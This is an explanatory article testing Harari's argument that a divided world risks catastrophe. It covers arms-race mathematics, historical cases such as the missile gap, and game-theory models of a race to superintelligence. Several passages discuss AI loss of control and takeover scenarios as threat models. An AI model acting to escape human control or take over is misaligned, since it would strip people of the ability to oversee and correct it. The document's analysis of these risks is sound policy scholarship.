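# AI arms races and ecological collapse: the evidence that a divided world risks catastrophe

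## The claim and the terms needed to test it

The argument that a divided world risks catastrophe begins with dangers that cross every border, which governments can remove only by acting together. Governments that see one another as rivals compete instead, and the competition makes the dangers worse. The argument's best-known advocate is Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian and the author of *Sapiens*, who applies it above all to war, artificial intelligence (AI) and the breakdown of the natural environment. Other writers make a similar argument about AI. *Can AI's Threat Awaken Humanity in Time?* (2026), an opinion article in Common Dreams, likens the competition to a "global suicide pact" that no participant feels free to leave. Whether they are right depends on whether AI competition is a runaway arms race and whether rivalry between nations could lead to a catastrophe from which humanity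 does not recover.

### Harari's argument

In February 2024 Harari lectured in Cambridge at the invitation of King's College and the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which researches threats to human survival. According to CSER's own account, *Disruption, Democracy & the Global Order* (2024), he named three threats to the survival of the species: ecological collapse, technologies such as AI, and global war. He spent most of the talk on war, which he called the key to the other two. He argued that a third world war could destroy civilisation directly. Even if it did not, everyone would be focused on fighting, and the world could neither spare the resources nor secure the cooperation to prevent ecological collapse or an AI catastrophe. Matthew Connelly, the centre's director, replied that the effects of war might not all run in the same direction. Harari added that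 a third world war might already have begun, without anyone noticing, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Taken strictly, this claim is about world war. Harari had argued years earlier for the further claim that rivalry short of war has the same effect. In *The age of disorder*, an essay for the *New Statesman*, Harari (2017) imagined a United States that bans the genetic engineering of human embryos while North Korean scientists carry on. If the work gives North Korea some economic or military advantage, Washington will be tempted to break its own ban. One country that takes a high-risk, high-reward path thus drags the others along, because none can let itself fall behind. Similarly, a government that slows its own economy to protect the climate, while others carry on as before, suffers more political damage than it can bear.

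Harari made the same point in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), writing that ecology, the economy and science had all become global while politics had stayed national (quoted in Quillette's review, also titled *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, 2018). In an interview about the book, he said that a serious and accelerating AI arms race had begun two or three years before (Worrall, 2018, *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?*). In a speech to the World Economic Forum at Davos, he described how almost any government would reason: we do not want killer robots, but we cannot trust our rivals, "so we must do it first" (Harari, 2020, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*). He said humanity would lose such a race no matter who won it. He named China and the United States as the leaders but offered no measurement to show that either was responding to the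 other.

In *Trump's world of rival fortresses*, a *Financial Times* essay of April 2025, Harari described Donald Trump's ideal as a "mosaic of fortresses", each behind its own military and financial walls. The Knowledge's newsletter summary of the essay, *Yuval Noah Harari on Trump's worldview*, picks out his objections that every fortress must divert money to defence and that nobody can reliably tell who is stronger, as Germany and Russia found after each expected to win by Christmas in 1914. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), he said that breaking the taboo on conquest would force every country to arm and make none of them safer. He has become more urgent about AI. In August 2026, he told *The Economist* that AI would probably take control within ten years if the race continued at its present pace, though he denied that this was inevitable,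 as InternetUA reported in Ukrainian in *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026). In October, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he warned against racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He did not call for a halt or pause to all AI development, because he thinks AI can do a lot of good in fields such as medicine and transport.

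Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. The dangers are global: harm that begins in one country reaches the others.
2. No state can remove them alone.
3. Rival states put their relative advantage ahead of goals they share.
4. So they race to build AI, and they do too little to protect the environment.
5. The result could be existential.

Racing means doing too much of something and neglect means doing too little, and their causes differ somewhat. Suppose a country can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, preventing damage worth 30 worldwide, including 3 to the country itself. The country would spend 10 to gain 3, so it declines, and the world forgoes a net benefit of 20. A country with no rivals would also decline, so self-interest is enough to explain environmental neglect, and rivalry can only make it worse. In AI, being ahead is a large part of the prize, so the argument depends much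 more on relative advantage.

In this argument, nationalism means the policy of putting a nation's relative advantage before goals it shares with others. A government that followed this policy strictly would reject a treaty worth 5 to itself and 8 to its rival, because its rival would gain 3 more. Harari, by contrast, defined nationalism at Davos as love of one's compatriots, and said that anyone who wants to protect them in this century must cooperate with foreigners. His model is the football World Cup, where France and Croatia compete fiercely under rules that both have accepted. He does not propose a world government.

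He fears a divided world order, in which rival states have no common authority that can make binding rules and the existing common institutions are losing force. He has compared the present order to a house that everybody lives in and nobody repairs. He does not think decay is inevitable, and he cites government budgets as evidence. He said in Cambridge that the Roman and British empires spent more than half of their budgets on their armed forces, whereas the world average in the early 21st century was about 7%, less than governments spent on health care. If states' behaviour has changed that much, rivalry is a matter of degree, and the claim has to be that the more divided the world is, the greater the danger.

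Harari's own account of the Cold War complicates the step from rivalry to failure. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals with no authority above them, yet Harari credited them in 2017 with having risen to the nuclear challenge. In Cambridge he went further, saying that without nuclear weapons a third world war would almost surely have broken out in the 1950s or 1960s, and that only the certainty of mutual destruction prevented it. Rivals can evidently hold back when each can see that it would perish too. In the 2017 essay, Harari distinguished global warming from the nuclear threat because warming is vague and slow, while nobody can ignore an atom bomb. Whether rivals would show similar restraint over AI seems to depend on which of these threats they think it more closely resembles. Governments would have much the same motive for restraint as the nuclear powers had if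 they believed the only winner of an AI race would be the AI, but not if they saw a decisive prize and a speculative danger.

### How bad is "existential"?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation but leaves recovery possible. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely but is not itself one.

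An imagined war can show how the terms differ. Two great powers fight with conventional weapons, and a million soldiers die. This is terrible, but it threatens neither civilisation nor the species. If both governments hurriedly hand control of weapons to AI systems that nobody has tested properly, the war becomes a risk factor, because it has made a worse disaster more likely. If the war turns nuclear, harvests fail and a third of humanity starves, but the survivors rebuild over the following centuries, it is a global catastrophe. If nobody survives, or if the survivors live permanently under machines they cannot overrule, the catastrophe is existential. The classification depends on whether people can recover, not on the number of deaths alone.

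Harari uses "existential" more loosely. In his Davos speech he applied it to mass unemployment and digital dictatorship, and said he was not talking about robots rebelling. In 2026 he told Klein that the main danger was things like AI boyfriends and girlfriends, which could alter the psychology of a generation, rather than robots shooting people in the street. A dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would meet the strict definition, but mass unemployment would not. Evidence for the milder harms does not support the final step of the argument.

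"Ecological collapse" means an abrupt and lasting loss of the functions of ecosystems or the climate on which societies depend. A fishery has collapsed if its stock crashes and doesn't recover after fishing stops, but is only in decline if it yields a little less each year. In Cambridge, Harari said that the ecological system was already collapsing, and pointed to the thousands of species that die out every year. Extinctions on that scale are a grave loss, but they don't by themselves show that societies are about to lose their food or water.

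### Why states want advanced AI

In 2024 Harari called ChatGPT an amoeba and asked what the AI *Tyrannosaurus* would look like. By late 2026 the leading AI systems work as agents that can take a goal, plan the steps, write and run software, and carry on with little supervision. They are also useful to attackers. InternetUA reports that the heads of several leading AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked the US Congress in June for tighter control of synthetic DNA orders, to stop people from using AI to make dangerous pathogens. More than a hundred technology companies later warned of a coming wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Harari told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, that an AI in a drone could itself choose which building to hit, and might even invent a weapon that nobody had thought of. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*,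 found experts in Silicon Valley expecting "recursive self-improvement", in which each AI model would train its successor, within a couple of years. A government that believes this has reason to fear falling behind, because a small lead might grow into one that nobody can close.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. Harari considers AI dangerous because it makes decisions, which no earlier technology did. He told his London audience in October 2026 that there is no example in history or evolution of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that chickens do not control humans. The comparison is limited because chickens had no part in designing humans, whereas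 developers train AI systems and can test them before release. Competition matters to the argument partly because it may shorten that testing.

### The security dilemma and the runaway race

States can end up in an arms race that none of them wanted. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to defend itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. Harari gives an example in *How to prevent a new age of imperialism?* After Russia invaded Ukraine, Poland almost doubled its army and military budget, and Finland joined NATO, the Western military alliance, because both wanted safety. But a Russian general sees a larger army to the west and a longer border with NATO, and may ask for more troops to face them, which gives Poland a reason to arm further.

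This isn't a pure example of the dilemma, because Russia had started a war of conquest. In a pure case, neither side wants to attack, and they compete only out of fear. The difference matters because inspections and reassurance can calm a frightened rival but do little to stop one that wants to dominate. Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI closely fits the second condition, since a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks is equally useful for repairing them and for breaking in.

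An arms race is a build-up of military or strategic capability by rivals, each responding to the other. It becomes a runaway race when each side's response outweighs whatever holds it back, such as cost or opposition at home, so that the race does not level off by itself, a condition that the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson put into equations. If each side answers ten new missiles with five, the build-up dies away. If each answers ten with twelve, it grows until something else stops it. Nobody can count AI capability as neatly as missiles, so the test has to rest on four signs:

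1. Each side responds to the other. The evidence is a decision that a government or company would not have taken but for a rival's move.
2. The pace keeps rising. An effort can be enormous and still be steady.
3. Somebody gives up safety because of a rival: drops a test, shortens a review or weakens a promise, with the rival's progress as the reason.
4. Attempts at restraint fail. The rivals refuse limits, or accept them and then break them.

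A runaway race should show all four signs together, because any one of them can have another cause. The pace may rise because computer chips get cheaper, a company may skimp on testing to save money, and talks may break down over an unrelated quarrel.

The signs also don't show whether the race is between companies or between states. Companies compete for customers even within a single country, and Harari told Klein that AI companies are competing to make the products people become most attached to. That contest would continue under a world government unless the government regulated it. The evidence supports Harari's claim about nations only if it shows that rivalry between states drives the race or stops governments from restraining their own companies.

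## Past arms races: whether they ran away and whether they led to war

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War. While there he began to describe the causes of war in equations, which he published in 1919. He let x and y stand for the arms of two countries, A and B, and wrote one equation for the speed at which each country's arms grow:

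dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

*The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) explains the term ky as A's reaction to B's arms, so a larger k means that A builds faster for each weapon B holds. The term −ax, which Richardson called fatigue, is the slowing effect of the cost of the arms A already has. The constant g is a grievance, such as a lost province, which would lead A to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. In B's equation, l, b and h correspond to k, a and g.

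Growth stops when both equations equal zero, which happens at these levels:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The two countries settle there only if ab > kl. To see why, suppose A permanently adds one weapon. B eventually adds l/b weapons in response, and A then adds a further kl/ab. The build-up dies away only if kl/ab is below one.

Take a = b = 1 and g = h = 1. With k = l = 0.5, each country settles at 2. With k = l = 0.9, each settles at 10, so a reaction less than twice as strong leaves five times as many arms. With k = l = 1.1 there is no level at which they can settle, and arms grow without limit. If both countries start with nothing, each one's arms develop as follows:

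| Time | k = l = 0.5 | k = l = 0.9 | k = l = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 8.6 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1,474 |

At the start, the race that levels off at 10 looks almost the same as the one that never levels off, but the additions shrink in the first and grow in the second. Richardson therefore distinguished the speed of a race from its acceleration, and thought accelerating races were dangerous.

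Because the condition depends on the product of k and l, one country that reacts weakly can be enough to make a race level off. If A reacts very strongly (k = 2) but B barely reacts (l = 0.4), the product is 0.8 and the race levels off with A at 15 and B at 7. But Smith notes that three countries can be unstable together even though each pair would be stable alone. A reaction of 0.6 to a single rival is below the limit of 1, but a country with two such rivals reacts to both, for a total of 1.2.

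### How well the equations fit real spending

Richardson tried the model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, and he took this as support. But exponential growth doesn't show that either side was responding to the other. If admirals and shipbuilders in a country with no rival won an increase each year equal to a tenth of the existing arms plus one, its arms would follow the right-hand column of the table exactly. Smith points out that growth like this can come from inside each country, or from two countries responding to a third.

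Later researchers estimated the equations from yearly figures to see whether one country's arms helped explain changes in the other's. Smith finds limited evidence in this work for any stable pair of equations of Richardson's type. In the most promising case, India and Pakistan, spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like a steady process of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries tested nuclear weapons. The results also depend on choices such as the exchange rate and the measure of spending, so researchers who try enough versions can probably find one that confirms what they already believed.

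The model is therefore more useful for defining a runaway race than for predicting one. Richardson said the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, and money, elections and other enemies can change the coefficients during a race.

### Whether arms races lead to war

Richardson's equations do not include a decision to go to war. He assumed that unlimited growth would end in war, and when a critic suggested that bankruptcy was the more natural ending, he replied that no state was known to have gone bankrupt in this way. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, had blamed the arms race for making war inevitable. According to the History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the 1930s seemed to support the opposite conclusion, because the democracies failed to outgun Germany, Italy and Japan. Richardson found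 little support for Grey's view in the work of historians, who mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars fought between 1820 and 1929.

Political scientists have since tried to answer the question by counting cases. In 1979 Michael Wallace examined which of 99 serious disputes between great powers had escalated to war. He multiplied the smoothed growth rates of the two sides' arms to get an index that was high only when both were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71.

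The contrast was so stark that other researchers scrutinized Wallace's method. Wallace had never published the index values, and critics could not reproduce them. The index also seemed to count cases in which only one side was arming. Most importantly, Wallace had split each world war into many separate pairs of countries, so one war counted many times as evidence. In 1983 Paul Diehl recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, adjusting both the cases and the index, and the relationship between arms races and war almost disappeared.

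Susan Sample then tried to explain the disagreement. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), she tested several measures of an arms race against several lists of disputes and found a positive and significant link every time. Removing the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. One of her comparisons, which applied Diehl's index to 257 disputes between major states, appears below beside the earlier results.

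| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample (1997) | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Diehl's difference rests on only three wars, so it could easily be due to chance. Sample's is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is far smaller than Wallace's. Even after an arms race, roughly three in four disputes ended without a war.

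All of these studies begin with a dispute, so they miss any arms race that frightened both sides out of starting one. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) avoided this problem by identifying arms races separately from disputes, among pairs of states that historians class as strategic rivals, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arming deterred them. But only 13 of 79 wars in the period came after an arms race, so most wars evidently don't need one.

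*The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) extended the work to smaller states and found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major states or between two minor ones, but not in disputes between a major and a minor state. The pattern may also be out of date, because among major states the escalation disappears after the Second World War. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason, but major states have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that it is difficult to separate the effect of the weapons from everything else that changed.

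### Rivalry as the common cause

The main difficulty is that hostility could cause both the arming and the war. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies, 30% of which become wars whether or not the two sides arm, and 200 disputes between milder rivals, 5% of which do. Bitter enemies arm more often, so suppose an arms race precedes 80 of their disputes and 20 of the milder ones. Then 25 of the 100 disputes that follow an arms race become wars (24 + 1), compared with 15 of the other 200 (6 + 9), or 7.5%. These rates are almost exactly Sample's result, even though arming has no effect in this example.

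In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (1998), Crescenzi and Diehl replied to Sample along these lines and asked for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Gibler and colleagues tried to answer the objection with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes, and they still found the association. But some rivals hate each other more than others do, and no dataset measures this well. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl returned to the question by studying arms races within the history of each rivalry. Scholars still disagree about whether arms races cause wars or are only a symptom of relations already heading toward war.

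Sample has defended a middle position, called the "steps to war", in which a dispute over territory makes war possible but unlikely, and governments then make it more likely through their own policies, including arming. The competing view is that governments arm because they see a war coming. In *Anticipating War?* (2016), Sample found that states do anticipate war, at least where they are already in conflict over territory, but considered this theoretically trivial. A government can correctly foresee a war that its own build-up has helped to cause.

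More recently, however, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) found no rise in conflict in the first few years after countries increased military spending. The study followed 161 countries over 75 years and compared each country with itself at different times, which removes fixed differences such as a permanently hostile neighbour. A 12% increase in spending was associated with a likelihood of conflict about 2% lower ten years later, relative to the average. Governments that expect conflict tend to spend more beforehand, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is. Benmelech and Monteiro therefore think the true effect is at least as peaceful as their estimate.

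This finding is less reassuring about great powers than it looks. Benmelech and Monteiro measured military spending whether or not a rival matched it, and most of the conflicts in their data were civil wars. They found no significant effect in either direction on direct conflict between two states. The later decline in risk occurred only in democracies, and the risk in autocracies rose slightly. Wars also became deadlier, as a 12% increase in spending was associated with 1.8% more battle deaths a year. A small change in how often wars happen may matter less for the risk of catastrophe than a change in how destructive they are.

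Arms races between hostile states are a warning sign of war and probably add somewhat to the danger. The evidence does not support Grey's claim that they make war inevitable.

### The Anglo-German naval race

In its Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900, Germany planned a large fleet with Britain as the intended opponent, according to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). The race became open between 1905 and 1908, when the Royal Navy introduced the *Dreadnought*, a battleship so superior to its predecessors that both countries had to start building again. Britain's long-standing policy was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. Smith cites this policy as a historical example of the reactions in Richardson's equations, since it automatically required a British battleship for every foreign one.

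In 1909 Britain overestimated German shipbuilding, which intensified the naval race. The Admiralty suspected that Germany was secretly building faster than its published programme and asked for six new dreadnoughts. Ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a noisy public campaign, the government ordered eight. The extra German ships the Admiralty had feared never appeared.

The race nevertheless ended before the war began. By 1912 Britain was clearly ahead, and Germany, with France and Russia on its land borders, was shifting money to its army. This is an example of Richardson's fatigue, though it applied to warships rather than to arms in general. The World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race* counts the naval race among the many causes of the war of 1914, but not as the main one. The case shows why the statistics are so hard to interpret, because antagonism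 between the two countries led to the race, which then deepened the antagonism.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Late that year, Air Force intelligence forecast 500 Soviet ICBMs for 1960. By early 1960 the CIA expected 36 by the end of the year and 100 by mid-1961. The true number at the end of 1960 was two, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The United States fielded its first ICBM some months before the Soviet Union did and never had fewer during the supposed gap.

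The forecasters knew that Soviet missiles worked because they had watched the tests. They could not see the factories and bases, so they inferred what the Soviet Union would build from what it could build. The CIA assumed an orderly rate of production, while the Air Force assumed a much faster one. *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975), a CIA history, traces their dispute to two estimates from late 1959. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages.

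The first Soviet ICBM was large and cumbersome, so Soviet planners deployed only a few and put their effort into a smaller successor. American analysts recognized this in the *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, which is in the Office of the Historian's collection. They estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, whereas earlier forecasts had been 140 to 200 by that summer. Even the new estimate was too high, as a later one in the same collection puts the first-generation missile at four launchers on a single site.

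Photographs did much to resolve the uncertainty about how many missiles the Soviet Union had. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, describes how the first successful American spy satellite narrowed that uncertainty in August 1960. But only a mission in late 1961 proved that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia. Until then, the Air Force could argue that the missing missiles were somewhere nobody had looked.

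By then the error had affected policy. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on a missile gap in 1960, and the United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. The error was only part of the cause, because McNamara settled on the final number well after the gap had vanished, and Congress and the Air Force wanted missiles in any case.

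American analysts put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 launchers by mid-1964. Some of the growth may have been a response to the American build-up, but Soviet planners had always intended to expand the force once the new missile was ready. An observer who saw only the totals would have thought all of the growth was a response to the Americans.

*Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013), by Toby Rider, argues that governments race partly because they are uncertain about each other, and that they learn from the race what the other is able and willing to do. This suggests that arms races are more than blunders, although they are wasteful and two governments that understood each other perfectly ought to be able to settle their quarrel without one. If Rider is right, better information should make races less likely to start, as well as shorter.

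### The rise and fall of nuclear stockpiles

Nuclear stockpiles grew for four decades and peaked in 1986 at roughly 70,000 warheads, by the usual estimate. By January 2026 the total had fallen by more than four-fifths, to about 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). It is still falling slowly because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads, but the number available for use rose by about 130 in 2025, to 9,745.

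The American nuclear stockpile shrank from a peak of about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 23,000 by 1986, while the Soviet one grew roughly fivefold, to 40,000 or more. On a simple reading of Richardson, the Americans should have kept adding warheads throughout. Instead, they retired short-range weapons, made their long-range missiles more accurate and fitted several warheads to each. The smaller total doesn't prove restraint, because the competition had shifted to things that a warhead count doesn't capture.

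Both totals finally fell because the relationship between the two powers changed. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted to spend less on arms and no longer saw the West as an enemy in the same way. The two powers signed treaties, and then the Soviet Union broke up. In Richardson's terms, the reactions and grievances shrank. This took about forty years from the first Soviet test, and in that time each country acquired many times the number of weapons needed to destroy the other.

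Each of these races ended or levelled off, so none ran away in the strict sense, but at least two did lasting harm. The naval race lasted about fourteen years and left two countries more hostile to each other. The nuclear race left arsenals that could still wreck civilisation even after four-fifths of the warheads were gone.

### What carries over to AI

The history of misjudging a rival's strength is the part that applies best to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government can photograph a data centre by satellite and estimate the number of chips inside, but still not know whether the engineers have found a training method that gets twice as much from the same chips. An AI version of the missile gap could therefore last longer than the original,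 and there may be no single photograph that ends it. Those who warn of a gap could also stand to gain from the response, as they did then. The Air Force gave the most alarming forecasts and stood to operate the missiles that followed, and an AI company that warns of a rival's lead may be asking for public money or lighter regulation.

Richardson's fatigue term fits AI much less well. Dreadnoughts and warheads earned nothing, so each one made the next harder to afford. AI is a general civilian technology, and selling it successfully brings in revenue and investment that pay for more. Growth then speeds up further growth instead of slowing it, and AI capability could grow exponentially even in a country with no rival. Rising investment is therefore weaker evidence of an arms race in AI than it would be for battleships.

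An AI arms race could also have increasing returns, with each advance making the next one easier, as when AI systems help to design their successors. Smith cites Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator's argument that the Richardson approach, which assumes constant or declining returns, no longer works for weapons of this kind. The leader's advantage then tends to grow, which gives those behind a reason to switch to some other weapon. But the same two rivals might also be able to settle at either a high or a low level of arms, so an agreement could move them from the high level to the low one, and they would stay there. Neither the naval race nor the nuclear one is a good guide to which of these would happen.

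The statistical studies are even less informative about AI. They measure how soldiers and military budgets relate to war, mostly in disputes between states before the nuclear age. Rendall and colleagues accept that an AI race would bring the familiar dangers of being overtaken and of starting a war, but add the danger that people lose control of the systems they are racing to build. Past races offer no comparable cases from which to estimate that danger, because weapons such as battleships could fail and kill their crews but could not take control of the forces that used them.

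## Mathematical models of a race to advanced AI

Researchers have no past cases to learn from, so they use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how a race could lead to an AI disaster. Their models show when self-interested rivals would race even though both would be better off holding back, and what would have to change for them to stop. The models cannot show whether an AI race is under way.

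### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to pause or to race, without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, when each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

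| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Here A does best by copying B, scoring 5 rather than 3 if it pauses when B pauses, and 1 rather than 0 if it races when B races. Both sides pausing and both sides racing are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone.

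In a prisoner's dilemma, each country gains by cheating even if it is certain that the other will comply, so a treaty has to punish cheating or reward compliance. In a stag hunt, neither country gains by cheating if the other complies, so the difficulty is convincing each that the other will. With the payoffs above, A should pause if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to pause. But if A's payoff from pausing alone were −10 instead of 0, A would need to be about 85% sure that B would pause, so countries that distrust each other can end up racing even in a stag hunt.

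Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. People who say that AI development cannot be stopped usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind instead. The United States might race because it believes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman point out that these same beliefs make a race extremely dangerous, since it could bring war between great powers or a loss of control.

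*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates the risk of ruin at which the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If the outcome where nobody builds superintelligence is worth 0, winning is worth W, ruin is worth −D, and the winner's AI has a chance p of bringing ruin, then a country that races while its rival pauses can expect (1 − p)W − pD. This is better than a shared pause only if p is below W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if ruin is as bad as winning is good, 10% if ruin is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses when both pause, but it does affect how much assurance each side needs that the other will pause, as the example of the 85% shows.

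### Why a leader gives up safety

In these games a developer either races or does not, but developers can also cut safety by a little or a lot. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety rivals would give up, and most later work builds on its model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

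Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth about s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

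s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, because anything higher would tempt the follower to overtake. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.5 and the risk falls to 50%. A leader whose lead is at least e can be completely safe. The follower never overtakes in this model, but the leader reduces its safety because the follower could.

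This supports part of Harari's argument, since hostility raises the danger even though every team wants to avoid a disaster. But the race does not run away in Richardson's sense, because each team settles at a fixed level of safety. A race can evidently level off and still be catastrophic if the teams settle at a very low level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can become more dangerous when they know more. The table shows results from their formulas for two teams. In the first column of results, the teams are bitter enemies and their capabilities can range from 0 to 2, so ability matters more than skimping on safety. In the second, they are less hostile and ability matters less.

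| What each team knows | Risk if e = 1, capabilities 0 to 2 | Risk if e = 0.5, capabilities 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's cannot tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it has less reason to accept the risk. If two teams know they are nearly level, they can see that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the second column shows that knowing both capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own.

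In the model, information does harm when it reveals a close race, but a leader that learns it is far ahead can act safely. The missile gap is consistent with this. The satellites revealed a comfortable American lead, so better information could have slowed that race. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach, which their formulas leave out.

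### Whether the fear of ruin restrains a race

In that model, a bitter enemy regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), ruin can be much worse than defeat. Two states choose between pausing, which carries no risk of ruin, and racing, which carries a 15% risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and ruin is a loss of C for both states. If the winner takes everything, the loser gets 0. The more capable state is more likely to win, and racing improves a state's chances against a rival that pauses.

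Four "worlds" can result, depending on C and on the gap in capability:

- **Preemption:** ruin costs too little to deter either state, and both race.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if the other does and race if the other does, as in the stag hunt.
- **Subversion:** the state in front pauses, but the one behind races in the hope of overtaking it.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states find it rational to pause.

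For equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give boundaries at C = 1.6 and C = 8.9, where C is the loss from ruin divided by the value of the prize. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two values, they are in the Trust world. Above 8.9, each state is better off pausing even if its rival races.

A clear lead can make a pause harder or easier to reach, depending on C. Suppose one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then pauses on its own once C passes about 1.4, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. If C is 2, the unequal pair could not agree to pause, though equal states could. If C is 5, the unequal pair would pause without any agreement, while equal states might still race out of mistrust.

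Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than critics assume. They cite opinion polls, experts' open letters and new government safety institutes as signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. They accept, however, that the scope for one is limited at present. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

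A state that pauses in this model still does some development. Against an equal rival that keeps racing, it has an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and it would do so safely. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of ruin from 15% to about 12%, which is the only reason to pause alone. If pausing meant stopping altogether, the risk would stay at 15% and the threshold of 8.9 would disappear.

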